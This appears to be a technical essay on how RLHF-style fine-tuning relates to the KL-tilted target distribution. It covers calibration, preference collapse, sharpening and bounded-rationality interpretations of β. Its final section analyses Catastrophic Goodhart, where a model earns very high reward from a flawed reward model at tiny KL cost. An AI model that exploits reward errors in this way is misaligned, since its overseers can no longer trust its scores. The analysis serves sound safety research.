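Researchers who emphasise mode-seeking assume that even a large language model can't represent its target distribution. Dymetman gives two reasons. First, earlier theoretical work found that for some language models and simple checks, no model that writes one token at a time can match the distribution of outputs that pass the check. Second, repeating one correct answer is much easier to learn than giving every correct answer the right probability, because the model only has to memorise one token at each position.

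As Shi and colleagues argued, a policy has to predict at every token how the response will end. At the first token of a hard mathematical proof, it has to predict which approaches will work. No network is likely to do this exactly for thousands of problems at once.

An exact match is a very demanding standard, though, and a network's inability to meet it doesn't seem necessary to explain the dropped answers in these experiments. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the starting network already solved 58 more problems than the trained model did. They also found that a seven-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, beat the base model of the same size at every k they tested. A network of this size can therefore combine higher accuracy with wider coverage, although that model learned from new solutions and was not trained to match a reward-tilted version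 of its starting distribution.

The Lean results point the same way. At α = 0.96, accuracy was within half a point of unpenalised GRPO's and pass@256 was 5 points higher. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the 5-point difference amounts to ten problems and pass@256 dropped back to 81.5 per cent at α = 0.97.

Defenders of the flexible-network view also have to explain why changing the divergence helps, since it would make no difference to a flexible network that reached its optimum. They answer that training doesn't reach the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues instead blame a target distribution that is already concentrated, but a concentrated target can't explain a fall in pass@k on trained problems with a 0/1 reward.

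The evidence fits a failure of training better than a lack of capacity, but it doesn't exclude a mixture of the two. To help separate them, Kruszewski and colleagues propose starting with a low α to encourage coverage and raising it gradually. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at the high α from the start, the path of training would matter. If both kept the same variety, the network's limited capacity would be the more likely cause. They have not run this experiment on a language model. Dymetman's 27-text model is the closest test, and in it the starting point made a large difference.

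## Does the prediction explain the change in calibration?

If a language model is calibrated, people can use the probability it assigns to an answer to judge how far to trust that answer. When such a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of 100 answers, about 70 of them are right. Large pretrained models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but fine-tuned models are often overconfident. Unlike a fall in pass@k on training problems, overconfidence can be a property of the tilted distribution, even when the reference model is perfectly calibrated.

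### Measuring the change

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by probability, usually ten, and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N)·|accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. An ECE of 0.2 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average.

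The usual repair is temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales:

p_i → p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the model less confident without changing the ranking of the answers, so the accuracy of the top answer stays the same. Researchers choose the T that makes the correct answers most probable on questions with known answers.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The pretrained models were well calibrated when a question listed its options by letter. After RLHF fine-tuning, the models looked very poorly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that no temperature could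 fix. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, cite OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report as evidence that calibration gets worse after RLHF.

RLHF usually follows instruction tuning, which is supervised training on example requests and responses. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effects of the two stages separately on LLaMA-7B. Instruction tuning made calibration worse, and more so with longer training or machine-written examples. The RLHF stage, which used PPO, did not change calibration significantly, however long it lasted.

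The tilted formula can't explain the damage to calibration from instruction tuning, because that stage has no reward and no KL penalty. If the instruction-tuned model then serves as the reference model, the tilted distribution inherits its poor calibration. The PPO result is less informative than it looks because Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and they had already found that LoRA limits the damage from instruction tuning. Their reward model also learned from rankings of general responses, so it may have given little reward for picking the right option in a test.

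### When a tilt is a lower temperature

Suppose that reward rises linearly with the reference model's log-probability, so that r(y) = c·log π_ref(y) plus a constant. Substituting this into the tilted formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β)

The predicted distribution is the reference model at a temperature of 1/(1 + c/β). Rescaling the trained model at a temperature of T = 1 + c/β would therefore recover the reference model exactly, along with its calibration. The temperature of 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues found corresponds to c = 1.5β.

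Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, prove a more general version. Adding a multiple of the reference log-probability to any reward has the same effect as changing the reference model's temperature. The optimum belongs to a family they call tempered and tilted:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α·exp(r(y)/β)

The ordinary tilted distribution has α = 1. To test this, a researcher could extend the regression that estimates an effective β by adding the reference log-probability as a second predictor of the log-ratio, alongside the reward. The coefficient on the reference log-probability estimates α − 1, which should be zero if the model matches the tilted distribution. A positive coefficient would mean that training had sharpened the reference model more than the reward can explain.

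Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, point out that lowering the temperature at each token is not the same as lowering it for whole responses. Suppose a model answers "No" and stops 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise answers "Yes" followed by one of three equally likely explanations. Halving the temperature means squaring the probabilities and rescaling them. Doing this to the first token lowers "No" to 31 per cent, but doing it to the four whole responses raises "No" to 57 per cent, because it is the most likely single response. The tilted formula applies to whole responses. In a multiple-choice test the answer is a single letter, so the two operations agree.

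### Overconfidence from a reward for being right

Correctness is not a linear function of log-probability, so we need a separate calculation for a model rewarded for correct answers. The following derivation is our own, not a published result.

Consider a large set of multiple-choice questions that the network can't tell apart. The reference model gives answer i a probability of p_i on all of them. It is calibrated, so answer i is right on a fraction p_i of the questions. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The network has to use the same distribution π on every question in the set, so its average objective is

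Σ π_i·p_i − β·KL(π‖p)

This is the usual objective with p_i as the reward for answer i. The optimum is therefore

π_i = p_i·exp(p_i/β) / Z

If p is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three answers, and β = 0.2, the optimum is about 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. The first answer is still right only 60 per cent of the time, so the model is now overconfident in it by 29 percentage points. This overconfidence is a property of the optimum rather than an optimisation error, and the chance of a right answer has risen from 46 to 56 per cent.

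Pretraining doesn't have this effect because its loss, the negative log-probability of the actual text, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. The expected reward for being right is highest when the model always gives the most likely answer, and only the KL penalty keeps the model from doing so. At β = 0.05, the optimum gives the first answer a probability of 0.999.

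If the network could tell the questions apart, each would have its own tilted distribution, with the odds of the right answer multiplied by e⁵, or about 148. The model would then be very confident and nearly always right. So the overconfidence depends on which questions the network can't tell apart. The prediction also covers only the training questions, and the overconfidence may or may not carry over to new ones, such as those in a calibration test.

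With two answers, the formula is easy to compare with a temperature. Let ℓ = log(p/(1−p)) be the reference model's log-odds for the first answer. Training changes them to

ℓ + (2p − 1)/β

Near even odds, 2p − 1 is approximately ℓ/2, so the log-odds are multiplied by 1 + 1/(2β), just as they would be at a lower temperature. The shift can never exceed 1/β, though, while the shift from a lower temperature keeps growing with ℓ. At β = 1/3 the multiplier near even odds is 2.5:

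| Reference probability | After training | After repair with T = 2.5 | Temperature needed for exact repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 2.48 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 2.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 2.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.95 | 1.64 |

A single temperature corrects the model's calibration to within 5 points everywhere, even though training did not actually change its temperature. The success of T = 2.5 in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment is therefore compatible with both accounts. To distinguish them, a researcher could plot the trained model's log-odds against the reference model's for many two-option questions. A pure change of temperature would give a straight line through the origin, whereas a reward for being right would give a curve that starts steep and flattens to a slope of 1 on questions where the reference model is nearly certain.

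### How far does one temperature go?

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the newest measurements in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*. They tested four open models from 2023 and 2024 on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show how well calibrated the strongest current models are. They also chose these models partly because they were poorly calibrated. The table gives each model's ECE before repair, with a temperature fitted to general instructions, and with a temperature fitted to other multiple-choice questions.

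| Model | No repair | Temperature from general instructions | Temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

A temperature fitted to similar questions worked well on all four models, but one fitted to general instructions made two of them worse. Jin, Wang and colleagues conclude that a temperature is specific to the data it was fitted on.

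The tilted formula gives no reason to expect the same temperature across tasks. If a correct answer adds R units of reward instead of 1, the multiplier near even odds becomes 1 + R/(2β). A learned reward model may reward correctness heavily in arithmetic and hardly at all in casual conversation, so the same β can produce quite different changes in confidence. Kadavath and colleagues' three tests may have been similar enough to share a temperature.

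The required correction also varies within a response. Xie and colleagues observe that answers and facts make up only a small part of most text, so a single temperature fitted to all tokens mostly reflects other words. Their method, Adaptive Temperature Scaling, adds one layer to the network to predict a separate temperature for each token. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Llama-2-7b-Chat had an ECE of 0.298. A single temperature reduced it to 0.270 and the adaptive method to 0.125. The advantage was much smaller for the 13-billion-parameter version on trivia questions, where a single temperature reduced ECE from 0.150 to 0.065 and the adaptive method reduced it to 0.061.

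Some of the adaptive method's advantage comes from its loss function, which pushes the model towards a uniform distribution wherever its top token is wrong. When Xie and colleagues tried two more standard losses in the same method, the errors on MMLU were 0.149 and 0.226. The comparison therefore overstates how much of the improvement comes from varying the temperature.

A tilt should affect some tokens more than others, because it raises or lowers a token's probability depending on the rewards that token is likely to lead to. Two ways of opening a sentence usually lead to similar rewards, so their odds hardly change. The odds of a token that commits the model to an answer can change a lot, because that token can greatly affect the reward. The evidence counts against the temperature being lowered equally for all tokens, but it is only weak support for the tilt, because imperfect training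 could also affect some kinds of token more than others.

Jin, Wang and colleagues also measured calibration on open-ended trivia questions. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped answers with the same meaning, and took each group's frequency as the model's confidence. This is closer to what the formula describes, because different wordings of an answer count together. The four models' calibration errors ranged from 0.05 to 0.14. Mistral-7B, which had the largest error on multiple-choice questions (0.335), had an error of 0.074 on this test. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different questions, but it suggests that a good part of the overconfidence is specific to choosing a letter.

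### Reward models that prefer confident wording

A model can also express confidence in words, for example by ending an answer with a confidence rating out of ten. This stated confidence is part of the response, so the reward model scores it along with the rest.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models give higher rewards to responses that state more confidence. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added random confidence scores. When they compared two copies of the same response, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with a confidence score of 7 to 10 than to the copy with a score of 0 to 3, whether people had preferred or rejected that response.

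Under the formula, even a small preference for confident answers has a large effect. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to claim high or low confidence after a given answer, and the reward model scores the confident version 0.5 higher. At β = 0.1, the confident version is e⁵ (about 148) times as likely as the other under the tilted distribution. A model that matched the tilted distribution would claim high confidence almost every time, whether or not its answer was right.

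The trained models behave in this way. On common-sense questions, two models with only supervised training gave a wide range of confidence scores, while the versions further trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ones. Leng and colleagues then trained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, PPO on Llama-3-8B with this corrected reward model had an ECE 6.4 points lower and accuracy 2.7 points higher than ordinary PPO. As a control, they ran PPO with the same prompts asking for confidence scores but the original reward model, and calibration was worse.

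This is good evidence that the reward causes much of the overconfidence in what models claim. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, this overconfidence is a failure of modelling, not of inference, and a better optimiser would make it worse. We can infer little from this evidence about the probabilities that models give to their answers, which can be well calibrated even if the stated scores are not.

### When people disagree

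When a question has no right answer and 60 per cent of people prefer one answer to another, a developer may want the model to choose that answer over the other 60 per cent of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues call this preference matching in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). With a Bradley–Terry reward, it requires π(y) to be proportional to exp(r(y)).

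The tilted distribution has a different ratio between any two responses:

π*(a)/π*(b) = (π_ref(a)/π_ref(b))·(preference odds of a over b)^(1/β)

The two targets agree in general only if β = 1 and the reference model assigns every response the same probability. With preferences of 60 to 40 in favour of response *a*, the preference odds are 1.5. If the reference model gives *a* a probability of 90 per cent and β = 1, the optimum gives it 93 per cent. If the reference model assigns equal probabilities but β = 0.1, the optimum gives *a* 98 per cent. Xiao and colleagues stress that a perfect reward model would not help. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the minority preference almost disappears.

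They cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and others, which found that language models often gave over 99 per cent of their probability to the dominant opinion. The formula can produce such numbers. If the reference model gives two opinions equal probability, a preference of 70 to 30 becomes 99 to 1 at a β of about 0.18.

Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the reference model. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and found that the model usually gave one of the two nearly all of their combined probability, perhaps because the responses differed in length. This comparison probably exaggerates the problem. A model can express the same opinion in many ways, so the probability of one text is weak evidence of how often the model takes that side. If half of the reference model's responses support each side, and the reward depends only on the side, the reference model adds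 no bias between the two opinions, however much the probabilities of individual texts differ. The small β would still amplify the majority's preference.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus that has a weight of one. The optimum is then proportional to exp(r(y)), which is the tempered-and-tilted distribution with α = 0 and β = 1. Applied unchanged, this fails for text because nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense and the reward model doesn't reliably give them low scores. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable each token is, is low for natural text. For OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the outputs had a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore keep the KL penalty for responses that are very unlikely under the reference model.

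They measured success by the KL divergence between the model's choices and the reward model's preferences on pairs of responses. The revised method reduced this from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The revised method's exact optimum would match the reward model's preferences on every pair above the likelihood threshold, so the remaining divergence suggests that training also fell some way short of the new target. The objection to the old target is still correct, because matching π* exactly would misrepresent divided preferences.

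### Sharpening or learning from the reward?

If fine-tuning only lowered the reference model's temperature, it would not need a verifiable reward. Some researchers argue that most of the gains from reinforcement learning do come from distribution sharpening, which concentrates probability on responses that were already likely under the reference model.

Mittal and colleagues compared sharpening with task-reward training, using the same reinforcement-learning algorithm for both. The sharpening runs rewarded a response's log-probability under the reference model, while the task-reward runs rewarded correct answers. Neither had a KL penalty. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 500 competition problems, which the model solves 58.3 per cent of the time before this training.

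| Training | Best early checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| Sharpening, fixed response length | 63.1 | 60.0 |
| Task reward | 66.8 | 66.9 |

Sharpening helped at first, but then accuracy collapsed while the sharpening reward kept rising, so the optimiser was working and the reward was a bad target. Each extra token lowers a response's log-probability, so the most likely response tends to be very short. When Mittal and colleagues held the response length fixed, most of the collapse went away.

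They also tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on harder competition problems. Two methods that sharpen the distribution without training did worse than ordinary sampling, and training on the task reward did better than every form of sharpening. When they trained towards tempered-and-tilted distributions, accuracy and stability generally improved as β fell, which gave the task reward more weight. Adding a little sharpening (α = 1.25) sometimes helped slightly on the hard problems.

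These results fit the tilted formula better than a change of temperature. If the reference model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, lowering the temperature makes that answer more common, while tilting by a verifiable reward makes the right answer more common. But accuracy can't show whether the trained models kept the reference model's odds among correct responses, so the experiment rules out a temperature change alone but doesn't confirm the tilted formula.

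Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, use the word differently, for training that improves success on one try but reduces the range of problems a model can solve in many. They derive the optimum when the objective is pass@k minus the usual KL penalty. It is again a tilted distribution, but with a different penalty weight for each prompt:

β_eff = β / (k·(1 − s)^(k−1))

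Here s is the optimum's success rate on the prompt. The effective penalty grows as s rises. At β = 0.1, the ordinary target raises a reference success rate of 50 per cent to almost 100 per cent. With k = 4, the target raises it only to about 72 per cent, which is enough for a 99 per cent chance of success in four tries. The k = 4 target also raises a reference success rate of 1 per cent to about 51 per cent.

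The same change of objective should reduce overconfidence. Consider again the questions on which the reference model's beliefs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with β = 0.2. If the model is rewarded for getting at least one right answer in four tries, we calculate that the optimum is about 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11, compared with 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01 for a single try. Repeating the favourite answer earns nothing extra when it is wrong, while spreading the guesses gives a better chance that one is right. Researchers could test this by training models with different values of k and comparing their calibration errors on the training questions.

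## Can a fine-tuned model be read as a boundedly rational agent?

A perfectly rational agent compares every option and takes the best one. Real agents lack the time, memory or computing power to do this, and theories of bounded rationality describe how they choose instead. In the information-theoretic version, the agent chooses according to the tilted distribution. A language model that matched this distribution would therefore behave like a bounded agent, but it wouldn't necessarily have the same limits. What we could infer about the model from the match depends on what β represents.

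### An agent that pays for information

A predator would catch any antelope that worked through every escape route before running. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, use this case to motivate a model of an agent that pays to deliberate. The agent has a prior policy, which is how it would act without deliberating, and it pays to change this into a better one. They make three assumptions about the cost of narrowing a set of possibilities to a subset:

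1. The cost depends only on the subset's share of the probability.
2. If the agent narrows the set in stages, the costs of the stages add up.
3. A less probable subset costs more.

Only a logarithm satisfies all three, so the penalty for narrowing the possibilities to a subset with share p is −β·log p, where β converts nats into units of utility. The penalty for narrowing them to a hundredth is therefore twice the penalty for narrowing them to a tenth.

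For a change of policy, the cost becomes β times the KL from the prior. The agent maximises the free energy

F(π) = E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where U is utility and π₀ is the prior policy. With the reference model as the prior and the reward as the utility, this is the fine-tuning objective, so the tilted distribution maximises it.

Ortega and Braun also give a physical argument for the cost. Squeezing a single gas molecule into a fraction p of its box takes work of −kT·log p, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A coin or a train can store the same information as the molecule's position, but turning a train around takes far more energy than flipping a coin. The theory therefore makes the cost proportional to −log p but doesn't determine the constant of proportionality.

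Ortega and colleagues interpret the same penalty as search effort. Suppose the agent draws options at random from its prior until one lands in a target set. If the set has probability p, this takes 1/p draws on average, and the penalty is β times the logarithm of that number. Each extra nat of KL divergence multiplies the average number of draws by e. Their derivation also defines utility through this search effort. In fine-tuning, however, the reward comes from a separate model or an automatic check, and developers choose β independently of it.

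### What a rejection sampler pays

Under this theory, acting optimally means drawing one random sample from the tilted distribution. Ortega and colleagues argue that an agent that always picked the most probable option would exceed its information limit. They get the sample by rejection sampling, which for a language model works as follows:

1. Draw a response y from the reference model.
2. Accept it with probability exp((r(y) − R_max)/β), where R_max is the highest possible reward.
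3. If the sampler rejects it, go back to step 1.

Accepted responses follow the tilted distribution exactly, and the sampler needs an average of exp(R_max/β)/Z draws per accepted response. In the four-response example at β = 1, it accepts 14 per cent of draws of response A, 37 per cent of draws of B or C, and every draw of D.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average draws | 3.5 | 17 | 20 |
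| Logarithm of average draws (nats) | 1.26 | 2.84 | 3.00 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0.20 | 2.25 | 3.00 |

This sampler does need more computation when β is smaller, but the KL doesn't measure that computation exactly. The average number of draws equals the factor by which tilting raises the probability of the best response, so the logarithm of that number is the largest log-ratio between the tilted and reference probabilities. The KL is the average log-ratio, which can be much smaller.

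The number of draws the sampler needs depends on how rare good responses are under the prior, not on how many responses are possible. If one response's probability is split among a thousand variants with the same reward, the sampler needs the same number of draws. A better prior reduces the search, and an agent whose prior always picked the best option would need only one draw.

Even for the sampler, β is not the penalty for each draw. Suppose each draw in the example reduced the reward by 0.1 units. The best strategy would then be to reject A and accept the first B, C or D, which takes two draws on average. This doubles the probability of all three, whereas a tilted distribution would raise D's probability by a larger factor because D has twice the reward of B or C. An agent's penalty is β per nat only if it rises with the logarithm of the number of draws, but computing bills normally rise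 with the number itself.

### Is β a price for computation?

Read literally, the bounded-rationality account treats β as a penalty on the computation a model does to find a better answer. This is hard to reconcile with how a fine-tuned network works, because it generates each token with one forward pass, which takes the same number of operations whatever β the developers used in training. The GPT-2 model that Amini and colleagues fine-tuned had a KL divergence of 6.76 nats from its reference. A rejection sampler would need at least 860 draws from the reference on average to produce one sample from a tilted distribution that far away, while the trained network generates its response once.

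A defender of the literal reading can reply that the search took place during training. Adaptive Agents' *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, a page on Ortega's website, describes such a procedure. It runs the rejection sampler with a β large enough that most samples are accepted, fine-tunes the model on the accepted ones, and repeats with the new model as the prior. In the four-response example, four rounds at β = 1 lead to the β = 0.25 distribution. If fine-tuning reproduced each distribution exactly, the rounds would take 3.5, 2.4, 1.6 and 1.3 draws per accepted sample, for a total of 8.8. Sampling the β = 0.25 distribution directly takes 17, the product of those four numbers.

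The saving grows with distance. If direct sampling needed e²⁰ draws, or about 485 million, 20 rounds could get there with a total of about 54 draws for each sample kept per round. The total grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of draws direct sampling needs, as the theory assumes. This is probably the strongest argument for the literal reading. But each round needs many accepted samples to teach the network anything. Developers also pay for training only once, regardless of how many responses the model later writes, and they don't raise β when chips become more expensive.

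The recipe's stopping rule also makes it a poor example of applying a KL penalty with a weight of exactly β. Training stops when every sample in a batch passes the acceptance test at the target β. Samples from the β = 1 distribution pass that test 42 per cent of the time, so all ten samples in a batch would pass about twice in 10,000 attempts. Training would usually continue well past the target. Counting rounds would be more accurate.

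Another defence comes from reasoning models, which work through problems in text, so a longer response takes more computation. *ARES* (2025), which presents a method for adapting how long a model reasons, proves that a cap on KL limits how much the average length can change from the reference model's. A standard inequality shows roughly how strong such limits are. If responses can have up to 10,000 tokens, a KL of 0.02 nats allows the average to change by at most 1,000 tokens. At 2 nats, the inequality allows any change.

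The KL penalty also applies in both directions. A model whose reference writes long solutions incurs a penalty for writing short ones, even though these need less computation. ARES separately subtracts a multiple of length from the reward, and that multiplier is much closer to a penalty per unit of computation than β is.

*Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) raises the more general problem that KL does not depend on how similar two options are. Suppose a reference model uses American spelling 1 per cent of the time and solves a certain problem 1 per cent of the time. Making either almost certain requires a KL divergence of about 4.6 nats from the reference. A rejection sampler would need about 100 draws in both cases, but the spelling is presumably much easier for a network to learn.

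β can still be a price in the economist's sense of a shadow price, which is how much an objective would improve if a limit were slightly looser. According to Lambert, the early controllers that adjusted β towards a target KL brought runs with different random seeds to the same KL, which made experiments comparable. Here β is the shadow price of a KL budget, but the developers chose the budget, and the model's computing power didn't determine it.

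### Does the behaviour fit?

On an as-if reading, β only has to describe behaviour and need not correspond to a real limit on the agent. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) defends this kind of abstraction on the grounds that an economist may only need a model that treats people as optimising under some limit, even though a psychologist may want to know where that limit comes from.

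Ortega and colleagues' deeper reason for taking an outside view is to avoid an infinite regress. If an agent tried to work out how much deliberation was worthwhile, that calculation would itself take effort, and so would working out whether to do it. They instead suppose that the agent simply pursues its utility until something interrupts it. To an observer, the resulting choice looks like a deliberate trade-off between utility and effort.

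Under idealised conditions, early stopping produces a tilted distribution without any KL penalty, so an observer could still describe the model as a boundedly rational agent that maximises a free energy.

Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can construct an objective for which a given policy is optimal. Similarly, any model is exactly its reference tilted by DPO's implicit reward. Reading a model as a boundedly rational agent is therefore informative only if we fix the reward independently of the model's behaviour. This reading also assumes that one number, β, can summarise all the agent's limits, so the same β should fit every prompt with comparable rewards.

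GRPO fails this test in theory, because its effective β at a stationary point varies with the difficulty of the prompt. The model could still be boundedly rational with a different information cost. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (Ortega, 2026) allows for this by replacing KL with the family of f-divergences. This family includes KL(π_ref‖π), the penalty that GRPO's usual KL estimator lowers on average. The broader theory could therefore account for the shape of GRPO's optimum, but not for how its effective β changes from prompt to prompt.

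Ortega also shows how to identify an agent's information cost from its behaviour. He simulated three learners with different cost functions on a task with four actions, and observed how their choices changed when he rescaled or slightly altered the losses. From these responses he recovered each learner's trade-off between loss and information. Researchers could do something similar with language models by training copies on rescaled rewards, but each measurement would need a new training run. Ortega's setup also differs in its prior, which is the agent's own average behaviour across situations rather than a fixed reference model.

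Changing the divergence doesn't make the as-if reading fit every case. With any strictly convex f-divergence as the penalty, the optimum changes the probabilities of two equally rewarded responses by the same factor. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment, runs with the same rewards settled on different numbers, which no penalty in this family can explain. The falls in pass@k on training problems are also hard to reconcile with the as-if reading.

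The as-if reading is more accurate in milder cases. The PPO model that Zhao and colleagues trained on toxic stories was about 1 nat from its target over 20 tokens, so the tilted distribution is a fair approximation of that model. Whether it is close enough depends on the purpose, because an approximation that predicts average reward well may be poor at predicting which rare answers the model still produces.

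### Limits that β does not price

A different approach identifies the model's boundedness with the gap between the model and its target, π*. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a predictor that has to choose its beliefs from a simple family because exact Bayesian inference is intractable, and treats this restricted family as a natural model of a bounded reasoner. For a fine-tuned model, the family is the set of distributions that the network can represent. Limited data and training widen the gap.

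In the free-energy theory, an agent with more resources has a smaller β and so a more ambitious target. In fine-tuning, doubling the size of the network or the number of training steps doesn't change the target, as long as the reward, reference model and β stay the same. The extra resources can only bring the trained model closer to it. The resources that limit a real network are therefore different from those that β represents in the theory, although a small β can make the target harder to reach.

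This view resembles bounded optimality, another approach that Ortega and colleagues mention, which looks for the best policy that a limited program can carry out. But the evidence suggests that training often falls short of even this standard. PPO missed better distributions that its network could represent, and so did gradient ascent in Dymetman's 27-text example.

Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, combines the two ideas in a model of communication. A speaker with unlimited computing power would consider every possible utterance and choose one that makes the listener understand its intention. A bounded speaker uses two components instead. A base speaker proposes plausible utterances, and an internal model of the listener judges whether they would have the intended effect. Multiplying the two gives the bounded speaker's distribution:

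speaker(u) ∝ base speaker(u) · listener model(intention given u)

In RLHF, the reference model is the base speaker, and the exponentiated reward takes the place of the listener model. Their product is the tilted distribution. Nguyen compares the reward model to slow, deliberate thinking and the fine-tuned network to fast, intuitive thinking, with reinforcement learning transferring judgements from one to the other. The comparison explains rather well why a fine-tuned model can respond in one pass, without a search.

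Nguyen lists three ways a bounded speaker can fail. The base speaker may rarely propose the best utterance, the listener model may misjudge listeners, or the inference algorithm may not find the best utterance in time. For a fine-tuned model, these correspond to a poor reference model, a wrong reward and an approximation gap, and only the approximation gap is a failure to match the tilted distribution.

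Nguyen also argues that every language model, even without fine-tuning, is a bounded pragmatic speaker because it can act as its own listener. This claim is much less informative. Multiplying a model's probabilities by themselves doesn't change its most likely utterance, but if the model samples its responses, it halves the temperature and changes the model's behaviour.

β also leaves out the limit set by the number of samples. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can produce in practice with finite sampling, search and training. Strict support is too weak for this purpose because almost any text has some probability under a language model. They distinguish behaviours that the model produces reliably, behaviours that appear only with many samples, behaviours that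 require a series of unlikely steps, and behaviours outside the model's support altogether.

The tilted formula alone can't capture these distinctions, because it can favour a response that a finite run would almost never sample. Li and Liu call accessible support a diagnostic concept with no unique way to measure it, so it isn't yet a precise alternative to β. The approximation gap is precise, but we can't tell from it which responses a model will miss or why.

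### Insurance against a wrong reward

The KL penalty can also be useful to an agent with no computational limits at all, if it distrusts its reward. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, prove that maximising free energy is equivalent to playing a game against an imaginary adversary. The adversary can lower the reward of each response y by an amount C(y), but it pays an exponential penalty for doing so. In the notation of fine-tuning, the objective is

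J(π) = min over C of { E_π[r − C] + β·(E_ref[exp(C/β)] − 1) }

where E_ref is an average over the reference model's responses. The adversary's best choice for C(y) is β times the response's log-ratio, so it takes most from the responses whose probability has risen most. At the tilted distribution, every response is worth the same after the adversary's changes, namely β·log Z. In the four-response example at β = 1, the adversary takes 1.26 from D and adds 0.74 to A, leaving each response worth 0.74.

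This game leads to a guarantee about errors in the reward. If the reward is the true value of a response plus an error x, then

average true value ≥ J(π) − β·log E_ref[exp(x/β)]

Suppose response D in the example is worthless, although the reward model scores it 2. The reference model's responses have an average true value of 0.45. The β = 1 distribution still averages 0.58, above the guaranteed minimum of 0.46, but the β = 0.25 distribution averages only 0.14 because it produces D most of the time. If the reward model had been right, the β = 0.25 distribution would have averaged 1.85 and the β = 1 distribution 0.94. Ortega describes the information cost as the price of insurance, and here the larger β protects against the reward model's error but gives up part of the possible reward.

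The guarantee applies to any model, whether or not it has reached the tilted distribution, so evidence about how closely models approximate that distribution threatens the robustness reading less than the as-if reading. A trained model that achieves a lower objective value has a weaker guarantee. The robustness reading also fits the way developers use the penalty. Adaptive Agents recommends limiting the tilt to avoid overfitting to a reward that may be wrong, and many developers drop the penalty when an automatic check makes the reward harder to exploit.

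Ortega stresses that no value of β is privileged. Different values represent different attitudes to risk, so a smaller β does not necessarily mean a more capable agent. He also warns that the outcome can be arbitrarily bad if the actual error lies outside the class of errors the penalty covers.

### High reward for almost no KL

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors of this kind. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the reward's error is heavy-tailed under the reference model, the average of exp(x/β) is infinite for every β, and the guarantee above is vacuous.

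With a heavy-tailed reward, a model can provably have an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL from the reference model. It does this by giving a tiny probability to responses with enormous rewards. For example, suppose the reference model earns a reward above t with probability 1/t², so a reward above a million has probability 10⁻¹². Raising this probability to 10⁻⁵ increases the average reward by about 20 but adds only about 0.00015 nats of KL. If rewards instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL could raise the average by at most 0.017.

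If the extreme rewards in the heavy-tailed case come from error, the model's average true value hardly changes, because the model almost always behaves like its reference. The high reward is then not evidence of quality, and the small KL is falsely reassuring. A small KL also doesn't mean that little search would be needed, since finding one of those extreme responses by sampling from the reference model would take about a trillion draws.

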